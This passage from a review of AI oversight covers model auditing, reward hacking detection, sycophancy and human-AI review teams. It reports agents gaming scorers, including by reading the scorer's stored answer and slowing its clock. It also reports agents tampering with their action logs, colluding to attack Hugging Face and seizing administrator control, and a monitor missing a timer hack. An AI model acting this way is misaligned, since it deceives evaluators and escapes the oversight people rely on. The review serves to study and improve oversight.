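Tools for examining the models' internal workings helped only a little. On the easiest group of models, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models taught from example conversations, they made almost no difference. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes underused a tool, couldn't tell useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into the right hypothesis. These are largely failures of skill, so an overseer with no training in machine learning would probably have similar trouble with a list of internal patterns, although nobody tested this. A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might get more out of the same tools.

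These results are compatible with those of Marks and colleagues, because their successful teams could search the training data and none of the tools in *AuditBench* allowed that. Models trained on documents were also easier to audit than those trained on conversations. Marks and colleagues also used documents, so their teams may have had an easier task than auditors would face with a goal that arose during ordinary training.

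The success rates also reflect lenient scoring, because an investigator could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Every model in the set had a hidden objective, so there is no false-alarm rate.

With only ordinary chat, the investigator reliably identified flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion, which appeared in many everyday answers. It identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. With the summaries of test conversations, it identified the deference in 41 attempts and the concern for animal welfare in 37, so a tool that makes an auditor worse overall can still help them find a behaviour they would have missed.

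### Three researchers and 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, around 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test began exchanging messages. About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating why. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

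The investigators concluded that most agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could make it pass them, rather than to steal the answers to their test. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, about 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer and about 30 wanted solutions or other agents' records, although the investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. In his own summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

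Some of the behaviour made sense only across many transcripts. For example, a few agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks, which might look like a malfunction in a single transcript. The investigators traced messages between agents and learned that these agents were gathering information for the rest of the group.

Asking for the right evidence also took expertise. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators asked how it had built this set and pointed out what might be missing, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. Even these were not entirely reliable, because agents had tampered with the record of their own actions in at least 96 of them. All the tampering the investigators found consisted of small, obvious tests.

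Three people could not have read all the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens, and more than 30 years of full-time work to read 1,300 transcripts of that length. The investigators therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

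The AI analysts made mistakes that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had submitted a malicious code change under an innocent description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. Another AI analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. METR expects other errors remain. About 5% of the attacking agents had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose.

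This was an investigation, not an experiment, so it has no catch rate, and nobody knows what a team of lay people would have found in the same records. Many agents stated their aims plainly in their private reasoning, so a careful lay reader might have understood some of the passages once someone found them. A lay reader would have been less likely to ask how OpenAI chose the transcripts or to doubt the AI analyst's account of another AI agent.

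No published experiment appears to have given lay raters, domain experts and machine-learning experts the same hidden objective to find. With the chatbot that favours one brand of painkiller, a customer could complain that it keeps mentioning the same brand. A machine-learning expert could count its recommendations and look for the cause in the training data, but would need a pharmacist to say whether the five brands are equally good, because the chatbot may just be giving good advice if the favoured brand is slightly safer.

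## Who notices that the goal was wrong

A system can also pursue the wrong goal openly, because the people who trained it rewarded something other than what they wanted. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used RLHF to try to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the clip in each pair that came closer to the goal.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot hand that moved between the camera and an object, so that it seemed in the clips to be holding the object when it was grasping nothing. A flat picture contains little information about depth, so a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made distances easier to judge. A second camera at the side, or a check of whether the hand was touching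 the object, would probably have revealed the failure too.

The preferences in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) came from non-experts, but a professor of robotics who saw only the same clips might have made the same mistake. The raters knew what a grasp was but didn't have a good view of it. Expertise would have helped mainly by making someone suspicious enough to ask for another angle.

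### Knowing what was wanted

The hand made no error by the researchers' measure, because people preferred its clips. To find a specification failure, an overseer has to compare the result with what somebody wanted, not just with the stated measure, and some of what that person wanted may not be written down.

Suppose a clinic asks a coding agent to speed up its patient-record search and judges the work with a timer. The agent slows the timer's clock, so the search appears to take a thousandth of the time. The receptionist will notice that she is waiting as long as before, even if she can't read code. A machine-learning expert might distrust the timer before anyone uses the program, because models are known to tamper with whatever measures them.

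Now suppose the agent does make the search faster, but by keeping copies of patient records in a folder that every employee can open. The timer is accurate and the receptionist is pleased. Someone who knows how clinics must handle patient records is most likely to object, even though nobody thought to include those requirements in the request. The maintainers who rejected code that had passed every test were often applying similar unwritten standards.

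People can often recognise what they want without being able to define it. In the 2017 research, a person taught a simulated robot to do a backflip in less than an hour by choosing between clips about 900 times. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula that rewarded backward rotation, with a bonus for height. The robot trained on the formula also did a backflip, but much less elegantly.

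### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of what went wrong.

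The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also thought the user ratings had probably made this worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

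Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of the model's personality. The results were generally good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing version. These users seemed to like the new model.

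A third kind of check, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", gave a different result. Experienced model designers spend time talking to each new model before release. They know the company's *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy. Some testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

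OpenAI therefore weighed good figures against a vague feeling, and released the update because the trial users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, two days of monitoring, including user feedback, had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

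The company then said that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression and the user trials looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy and planned an early-access phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

Willison (2025) argues on his blog that OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the expert testers' vibe checks. This is fair criticism of the decision, but the episode is weak evidence that expert testers can detect flattery. We know about the testers' unease because the release went badly, but OpenAI's account does not give their false-alarm rate for other updates. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, so even a complete record would be short.

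There is still some reason to think the testers' warning was more than luck. They knew what the model was supposed to be like and could react to anything in a conversation, whereas each automated test could detect only what it was designed to measure. A reasonable response would have been to delay the release and find out what felt off. A test for flattery might have settled the matter quickly.

Users in the trial presumably liked the answers, but a thumbs-up can't show that an answer was pleasant and its advice unwise. After the release, user feedback helped to reveal the problem within days, probably in part because many more people were seeing the answers. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If one in 10,000 had complained about flattery, that would have been 50,000 people, while a trial with 10,000 users would have produced one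 complaint.

### A habit traced to its reward

In a later case at OpenAI, users and a researcher each noticed part of the problem. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began looking for verbal habits that might explain it. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in the model's answers asked colleagues to count those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

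The numbers did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when users and staff noticed many more of these creatures. OpenAI then found that 66.7% of goblin mentions came from the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style that accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers. Goblins were therefore about 78 times as common in Nerdy answers as in others. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit had then spread to answers in other styles.

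Any reader could notice a goblin mentioned in an answer, and a single mention did no harm. But people could only see that the habit was growing by counting mentions across many conversations, and they needed access to the training rewards to find its cause. OpenAI found the cause only after GPT-5.5 had started training, and its employees noticed the goblins again as soon as they tested that model for coding.

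### How evaluators find test-gaming

Developers and evaluators usually score coding models automatically, which gives the models many chances to earn a high score without doing the work, a behavior researchers call *reward hacking*. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a program that did a calculation quickly. The scorer had already computed the right answer for comparison, and o3's program found that answer in the scorer's memory and returned it. The program also interfered with the timing, which made it appear almost infinitely fast.

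o3 did not misunderstand the task. It answered no all ten times METR asked whether its plan followed the user's intention. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that on another task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of attempts, with or without "Please do not cheat" in the instructions. Evaluators therefore can't rely on clear instructions to prevent cheating and have to look for it.

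Unusual scores are one sign of cheating. METR's staff read the attempts with suspiciously high scores and found cheating on three groups of tasks. They then read every attempt on those tasks and found far more, because much of the cheating had failed and so had not produced unusual scores.

Looking for high scores does not catch cheating when honest attempts can reach the maximum score of 1. For such tasks, METR used an automated monitor, a language model that read the records of each attempt and flagged suspected cheating. Both methods raised many false alarms, so people checked every flagged attempt.

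METR compared the monitor with the search for high scores on one set of attempts by an older model. Both methods found the same two cases of cheating. The monitor found two more and the search found one more, so the monitor caught two of the search's three cases. If the methods' misses were independent, the monitor's four cases would be about two-thirds of the total, which would be about six, including one that both methods missed. If both tend to miss the same subtle cases, there could be many more.

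METR (2025) later built MALT, a collection of 10,919 records of AI agents at work, to measure monitors properly. METR staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 by hand. The best monitor caught 87% of the reward hacking with a false-alarm rate of 5%, which gives a *d′* of about 2.8. The people who checked AI marking or AI-written assertions were far less sensitive. However, many of the reward-hacking cases were obvious, and researchers had found them using unusual scores, keyword searches and other models. Cases that escaped these methods are not in the collection, so the true catch rate is probably lower.

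Even with a monitor this good, people would have to read many attempts that involved no cheating. METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's attempts on one large set of tasks. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would include 70 cases of cheating. The monitor would catch 61 of them and raise about 497 false alarms, so only about one flag in nine would be correct.

Monitors also miss failures that a programmer would see at once. The clinic's slowed clock is based on a case from MALT, in which an agent made the scorer's clock run 1,000 times too slowly. A comment in the agent's code described this as shrinking "the notion of time seen by the scorer". A monitor running on o4-mini gave the attempt a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and reported that the agent had not interfered with any timers.

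Cheating is sometimes easy to spot in the records, because a model may state openly that it is cheating. In other cases, METR found that the reader had to know the task and study the code carefully. Telling a clever shortcut from a cheat can take specialised knowledge, and even experts may have to make a judgement call. On one task, agents often tried to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking but acknowledged that it is unclear whether they are really cheating.

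CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also used a language model to search its old test records for cheating, and people confirmed each successful cheat. In one case, o4-mini had to fix a bug that made a check in the program fail, but it switched off the check instead. In another, GPT-4o had to crash a server by exploiting a particular security flaw. It instead sent random data until the server stopped responding.

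The server did crash, so the scorer correctly marked the stated result as achieved. But the test no longer measured whether the model could exploit the flaw. For this reason, NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the instructions forbade the method. It also credits users of SWE-bench Verified with discovering that agents could look up future versions of the code they were supposed to fix.

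A copied solution may be correct, so checking the finished code won't reveal the copying. In June 2026, the coding company Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at another coding benchmark. According to Rogero, the auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

An evaluation's result can depend heavily on how cheating is scored. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Counting detected cheating as failure gave about 11 hours, leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures reliable. The model had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same setup.

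METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported this behaviour, because more dangerous tendencies might be noticed too. METR would worry more if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, since training might have taught the model to hide it. But OpenAI has also missed serious misbehaviour for long periods. Before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's models had exploited an internal software system for more than two months, first to exchange messages and later to gain administrator control. According to Rogero, OpenAI learned of this only when the system crashed.

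In nearly all of these cases, machine-learning experts designed the search and AI models did much of the reading. Nobody appears to have tested whether programmers without that background, or lay users, would find the same cheats. Some lay users would probably notice the consequences. METR observed in 2025 that when a model's cheating left a program broken, the fault was usually easy to notice by using the program. A user could then report that the program doesn't do what they wanted, even without knowing that the model had tampered with a test.

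### Steering a project through small decisions

It would be better to find out what the user wants before the system does the work. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this. A person who wants a website usually begins with a sentence or two, and the AI system has to guess the rest. With this method, a model breaks the project into a tree of small decisions, covering the site's purpose, main functions, technical requirements, business rules and design.

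At each point the user chooses from a few options or ranks them, and may also answer "don't care" or "don't know". A university employee, for example, might rank quick access to information above attracting applicants. The model records each preference and revises the remaining questions to reflect it. At the end, it writes a requirements document that a coding agent can use to build the site.

To test the method, the researchers used AI to write requirements documents for 37 real websites and treated each as what a user secretly wanted. The user was in most cases another AI model, DeepSeek-R1, which had the full document and instructions to behave like a non-expert. A third model counted how many of the intended requirements appeared in the final document:

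| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Ordinary conversation | Small decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

Zhou and colleagues' headline improvement of 54% is the relative gain over ordinary conversation with Gemini. With Claude, the method was only about two percentage points better than asking no questions. Giving the five parts of the document equal weight when averaging the scores would reduce the gain over conversation from 54% to 31% for Gemini, and from 33% to 18% for GPT-5.

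Only one real non-expert took part in the study of the full process, working through ten projects with GPT-5. The documents matched the intended requirements better as this person made more decisions, but the study did not include a comparison with someone who had an ordinary conversation or made no decisions. The simulated user was a fairly good substitute on single questions, where people agreed with it 68% of the time and with one another 72% of the time. GPT-5 and Claude were unsuitable as simulated users because they would not answer "don't care" or "don't know" as a non-expert might.

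One of the real user's projects, a tool for monitoring website speed, shows how an omission can survive this process. When the model asked what should count as "slow" and how readily the tool should send alerts, the user accepted the recommended option both times. The final document left out two intended features: a way for other programs to use the tool and a version that technical staff could run by typing commands. A user who accepts a recommendation leaves the decision to the model, and may not think to request a feature that no question mentions. A programmer would be more likely to ask for both features.

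Zhou and colleagues also assumed that users know what they want from the start. Real users often change their minds when they see the result, and the researchers warn that their method could build on an early misunderstanding until the whole project serves the wrong goal. They don't intend it for safety-critical work. Still, the results with GPT-5 suggest that a series of easy questions can reveal much more of what a user wants than an open conversation can, at least when the user is simulated and has a detailed goal in mind.

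### What the public wants from a model

A website's owner can say what the site is for, but a chatbot's general behaviour affects millions of people who want different things. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of at least five questions on which reasonable people might disagree, and explained their choices. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

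On average, people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. They agreed especially often on honesty, expressing uncertainty and fairness. Disagreements clustered in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% may overstate how well the written rules match public opinion, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, which could account for some of the agreement.

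The researchers used the disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec in two ways. A language model looked for patterns in the rankings and suggested new wording, and a researcher read people's choices and explanations. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated approach had missed. OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality.

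The public supplied preferences, but OpenAI's staff decided what they implied and whether to act on them. The participants never saw the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their own views in them. OpenAI also chose the questions, and participants had to be able to read English.

There were good reasons not to adopt every majority preference. A participant can judge whether a political answer seems fair, but can't tell from the answer alone whether a more permissive rule would let someone run a mass persuasion campaign. Participants also judged each answer without weighing one principle against another, so they could approve of erotica without having to consider children's safety.

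Lay people have the best claim to say what they want from a system and how they want it to treat them. An expert can't correct a user who finds a chatbot's tone patronising, or a parent who says that "tidy the floor" didn't mean putting the toys on the bed. Lay people's views on shared rules should count because the rules affect them, although no group of users can speak for everyone. But people may need expert help to see what a choice involves, and a quick rating may not match what they would want after thinking about it. The mother with the sore knee knows best how much pain she would accept to avoid a risk of bleeding, but she needs a pharmacist to tell her how large the risk is.

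## Combining overseers with each other and with AI assistance

The mother with the sore knee, her pharmacist and an AI checker might each catch a fault that the other two miss. Together they can do better than their best member alone only if they make different mistakes and someone can tell which of them to believe when they disagree. In a study published in October 2026, Shi and colleagues tested how often this happens.

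The 416 participants came from Prolific's pool of workers for AI tasks and were paid $15 for a session of about an hour. The 3,957 items included chatbot messages that might be deceptive, tasks that a household robot might need to refuse, and questions about facts, culture and fairness. Three people judged each item without AI assistance, three others judged it with one form of assistance, and three more with another, for a total of 35,613 judgements. Each trio's verdict was its most common answer.

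### Opportunity and risk

Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. Shi and colleagues use *opportunity* for the share of items that people get right and the model gets wrong, because listening to people on those items would correct an error. The *risk* is the share that people get wrong and the model gets right.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
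| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

People and Sonnet were both wrong on 22.0% of the items, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right on the other 78.0%. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 13%, so they tend to fail on the same items.

But two models' errors overlap even more. In seven of the eight sets of items, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini 3 Flash did, although people were less accurate overall than either model. A developer who wants a second opinion on Sonnet's work may therefore gain more from three online raters than from another good model.

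Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which both people and models made many mistakes, and rejected several benchmarks that models had nearly solved. In everyday use, there will often be less room for people to improve on a model's accuracy. If a model is right 98% of the time, adding a person can raise accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

### Deception, danger and bias

The overall figures hide large differences between tasks. These are the results on the items set aside for testing:

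| Task | People | Sonnet | Perfect choice between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this chatbot message deceptive? | 46.9% | 46.6% | 61.5% |
| Should the robot refuse this task? | 84.7% | 78.3% | 88.3% |
| Fairness questions from law and medicine | 37.9% | 84.5% | 91.4% |
| Factual questions that need a search | 80.4% | 81.2% | 91.2% |
| Which reply did the user prefer? | 46.1% | 53.4% | 70.4% |

People were better than Sonnet at recognising dangerous household tasks. On tasks that named the objects and actions involved, they refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that they accepted. They were also more cautious in general, refusing 15 safe requests that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused one that they accepted. Refusing some safe requests still seems worthwhile if it stops a robot from doing something dangerous. However, only 11 people made all the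 unassisted judgements on robot tasks, so a few careful individuals could have had a big effect on the results.

With deception, people helped mostly by raising fewer false alarms than Sonnet. Some of the messages were reports from an AI trading agent that had received insider tips. Sonnet called 31 honest reports deceptive that people recognised as honest, while people called two honest reports deceptive that Sonnet judged correctly. Sonnet also caught four deceptive reports that people missed, and people caught none that Sonnet missed.

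Some of these verdicts are debatable. In one report labelled honest, an agent that had bought shares after repeated tips told its manager that it had considered the tips but had not acted on them directly, which a reasonable reader could call misleading.

The fairness questions asked when it is right to treat groups of people differently, and drew on legislation and medical sources. Lay raters did very badly on them, probably for the same reason that they struggle with other legal and medical claims. AI assistance raised their score by more than 30 percentage points, to 69.0% with Sonnet and 72.4% with Gemini. Sonnet alone scored 84.5% and Gemini alone 72.4%, so the assisted raters did no better than the model helping them, at least on these 58 questions.

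### Why assisted people caught fewer errors

One form of assistance, which used Sonnet, showed raters three possible answers in random order, each with a short argument, without revealing which answer Sonnet favoured. This was meant to help raters recognise the right answer by letting them see it next to a wrong one.

In the other form, Gemini divided an item into smaller questions and answered each several times. It filled in the answers it gave consistently, which the rater could change, and the rater answered the rest. Gemini then either divided the open questions further or combined everything into a final answer for the rater to review.

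Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% to 61.7% with the three answers and to 64.5% with the smaller questions. But the share of items that people got right fell from 36.7% to 20.6% among those that Sonnet got wrong, and from 36.2% to 21.8% among those that Gemini got wrong.

The averages don't show this because assistance also helped people when the model was right. Per 1,000 items, Sonnet gets 347 wrong. People get 127 of those right without help and about 71 when they see Sonnet's three answers, a loss of 56. On the other 653 items, their right answers rise from 498 to about 546, a gain of 48. The total falls by only eight, but people lose nearly half of the right answers that could correct Sonnet's mistakes.

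When Sonnet favoured a wrong answer and a correct one was on the list, people chose the correct one only 11% of the time for deceptive messages and 16% for users' preferences. Since they could not see which answer Sonnet favoured, its influence must have come largely from its arguments.

In one conversation, a user asked a chatbot which statement about eating disorders matched "my demographic trend", and the chatbot answered as if the user were male. When the user then asked what it knew about their gender, the chatbot said it had no information. All three unassisted raters called this reply deceptive. Sonnet generated an argument that the reply was truthful, and two of the three people who read the argument agreed.

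The smaller questions often left people with little to do. In the collection about culture, Gemini had already answered 96% of them, so most raters were reviewing its work. The questions can also steer raters toward the wrong answer. When raters had to choose the better of two replies to a worried user, Gemini asked which reply was more empathetic and filled in the same reply as the answer to both that question and which was better overall. All three assisted raters agreed with Gemini, whereas all three unassisted raters had correctly picked the other reply.

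Shi and colleagues can't show that assistance caused the fall in catches, because they collected the unassisted and assisted judgements in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random. But the assisted groups did worse where the model was wrong and better where it was right, as one would expect if they were following it. A less careful group would presumably have done worse in both cases.

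No domain experts took part, so it is unknown whether experts such as pharmacists would have kept more of their corrections. The assistants had no web search, although the models did when they answered the factual and cultural questions on their own. This may help explain why the three answers lowered people's accuracy on factual questions by 26 points.

Showing raters evidence without the model's verdict may work better. Jain and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues build on, found that raters relied on AI more appropriately when they received search results and evidence this way. For example, a checker could show the daughter the leaflet on warfarin and let her decide about the ibuprofen herself.

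### Choosing whom to believe

When a human judges without AI assistance, someone still has to choose between the human's verdict and the AI's. Shi and colleagues found that trusting whichever side was more confident did worse on average than always trusting the better side. Across 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures, and human and AI judgements, the average gap was 0.3 points, even with the best rule for each combination.

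Confidence is a poor guide to who is right. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The worst cases are confident wrong answers. On each of 39 unsafe robot tasks that people judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so the rule never used the people's answers.

An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found the same problem with a different model. More than 420 lay raters and GPT-5-mini answered questions about knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. People scored 49.9%, the model 68.9% and the best combination 69.3%. The opportunity was 8.9%, smaller than in the later study. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence did not predict whether it was right.

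Xu and colleagues also gave people the model's two most likely answers on items where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came where the model was right. Where it was wrong, people improved by 5.3 points, which could easily be chance, whereas in the later study they got worse. The items here were very hard, so people got fewer right without help and their accuracy had less room to fall.

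Breaking tasks into smaller questions did not help detect deception. Given a conversation that included gardening advice, the model produced questions about gardening but none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Shi and colleagues tried to fix this by making the model explain how each question served the overall goal.

Xu and colleagues report a pattern that could guide the choice between a person and a model better than confidence does. People noticed social manipulation and the warning signs of everyday fraud, while the model detected technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine work. Shi and colleagues turned such patterns into instructions for an AI system that assigned each question to a person or a model, but this did no better on average than using only people or only the model.

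A third overseer could settle the disagreements instead. In Shi and colleagues' data, exactly one side was right on 28.2% of items. Always siding with Sonnet resolves 55% of these correctly, so an expert would be worth consulting only if they did better. An expert who resolved 80% correctly would raise overall accuracy from 65.3% to about 72% while reviewing less than half of the items. Nobody has tested this arrangement on these tasks, and it can't help where people and the model agree on a wrong answer.

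### Specialists who only rule things out

Sometimes no single expert knows enough to settle a question. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) proposes a way to measure a model's accuracy using specialists who each know only their own field.

Suppose a model decides whether each patient's chest pain comes from the heart, the lungs, the stomach or the muscles. For each patient, the hospital picks one of four specialists at random and asks only whether the pain comes from that specialist's organ. If the cardiologist says yes, the hospital has the answer. If she says no, the hospital can rule out the heart, even though she may not know the real cause.

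Let *K* be the number of options, *A* the model's accuracy, and *r* the share of the "no" cases in which the model had chosen the option that the specialist ruled out. A correct model never chooses the ruled-out option. A wrong model has chosen one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and the specialist has ruled out one of those at random, so the two match with probability 1/(*K* − 1). Therefore

*r* = (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1), which gives *A* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*r*

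With 400 patients, the hospital should get about 100 yeses and 300 noes. If the model chose the ruled-out cause in 20 of those 300 cases, *r* is 6.7% and the model's accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.067, or 80%.

Ruling out one option gives the hospital less information than a full answer does. The estimate from these 300 patients has a standard error of 4.3 points, compared with 2.3 points if the hospital knew the true cause for all of them. To match that precision, it would need 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many patients, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the model's accuracy. Here that is 1,050 patients. With 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time, it would need 71 times as many.

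The formula is valid only if the hospital chooses the specialist at random. Suppose the model is wrong about 60 of the 300 patients, so its true accuracy is 80%, and the hospital asks whichever specialist seems most relevant. That specialist will often rule out a tempting wrong answer. If the model gave the ruled-out answer in 30 of the 60 cases, *r* would be 10% and the estimated accuracy only 70%. If specialists instead ruled out only absurd options that the model never chose, the estimate would be 100%.

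Specialists' mistakes distort the estimate in a similar way. If the cardiologist and her colleagues ruled out the true cause in 15 of their 300 "no" answers, the model would be marked wrong in those cases whenever it had chosen correctly, and the estimate would fall from 80% to about 69%. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be biased or unsure and that their fields overlap, and they point to existing variants of the method for such cases.

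The researchers simulated the specialists' yes-or-no answers from datasets with known answers, so the results test the mathematics but not real specialists. On medical licensing questions, estimates from 300 ruled-out options averaged 92.7% for GPT-5-nano, the same as its score on the full dataset. On a general knowledge test, the average estimate was 77.0% against a full-dataset score of 78.0%, but the estimates varied widely between three runs. For classifying Japanese companies into 16 industries, the estimate was 10.8%, while full answers gave 19.4%.

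Yin and colleagues also used judgments that only rule out an answer to guide an automated search for better ways of organising AI agents. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks, which suggests that such judgments can help train systems as well as score them. Combining many of these judgments with a few full answers generally gave steadier estimates than using either alone.

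The method needs a list of possible answers and a specialist for each, so it can miss failures that no single specialist is asked about. For example, ibuprofen may be reasonable for a patient's knee and warfarin for the same patient's blood clot, but taking them together is dangerous. A specialist asked only about the knee has no reason to mention the danger.

### What AI and human reviewers each noticed

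Scientific peer review already combines several experts. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (May 2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could also read the papers' supplementary files and code.

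For the best human reviewer of each paper, 92% of criticisms were correct, compared with 82% to 86% for the AI reviewers. But GPT-5.2 had the largest share of criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported, at 60% compared with 48% for the best human. The comparison somewhat favours the AI reviewers, because they were limited to five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers made nearly nine on average and often included small points.

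About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing that a human reviewer had written, and 82% of these were correct. The scientists especially valued it when the AI reviewers checked statistics and read the code. When reviewing a paper on modelling solids with neural networks, GPT-5.2 compared the equations with the code and found that readers could not tell which version of the method the researchers had used. The scientist who judged this criticism said they don't regularly check code, because it takes too long.

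About 41% of the human reviewers' correct, significant and well-supported criticisms matched no criticism from any of the three AI reviewers.

The most common complaint about the AI reviewers' bad criticisms was that the reviewers didn't know what a field considers normal. For instance, GPT-5.2 criticized a CERN particle physics paper for not publishing every setting needed to reproduce its analysis, although physicists there keep such details within the collaboration. The AI reviewers also reported omissions that did not exist. Claude Opus 4.5 said a paper on air pollution had not corrected a known bias, but the paper explained its correction in eight lines.

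Kim and colleagues then calculated what authors would receive from different panels of three reviewers. They counted a criticism as useful if it was correct, significant and well supported, and as distinct if no one else on the panel had made it:

| Panel | Criticisms per paper | Useful and distinct |
|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 | 3.9 |
| Two humans and one AI | 21.4 | 3.9 |
| One human and two AIs | 17.1 | 3.5 |
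| Three AIs | 12.7 | 1.8 |

Replacing one human reviewer with an AI did not reduce the useful and distinct criticisms, and it gave authors less to read. Replacing all three halved those criticisms because the AI reviewers repeated one another. The measure penalizes repetition heavily, since a serious flaw that two reviewers notice adds nothing to the score even though the authors hear about it. But the result fits Shi and colleagues' finding that models share mistakes with one another more than with people.

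### Assigning overseers

No experiment has tested a complete scheme for dividing the work, but the evidence on each kind of failure suggests a reasonable starting point:

| Failure | Who should look first | What they need to see | Whom to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A program or a lay rater | A complete database | A domain expert, if the source exists but may not support the claim |
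| Specialised false statement or omission | A domain expert, or a lay rater with that expert's checklist | The patient's record or the client's file | The patient or client, who may know facts missing from the file |
| Code defect | Tests and an AI reviewer | The whole project | A programmer who knows its unwritten rules |
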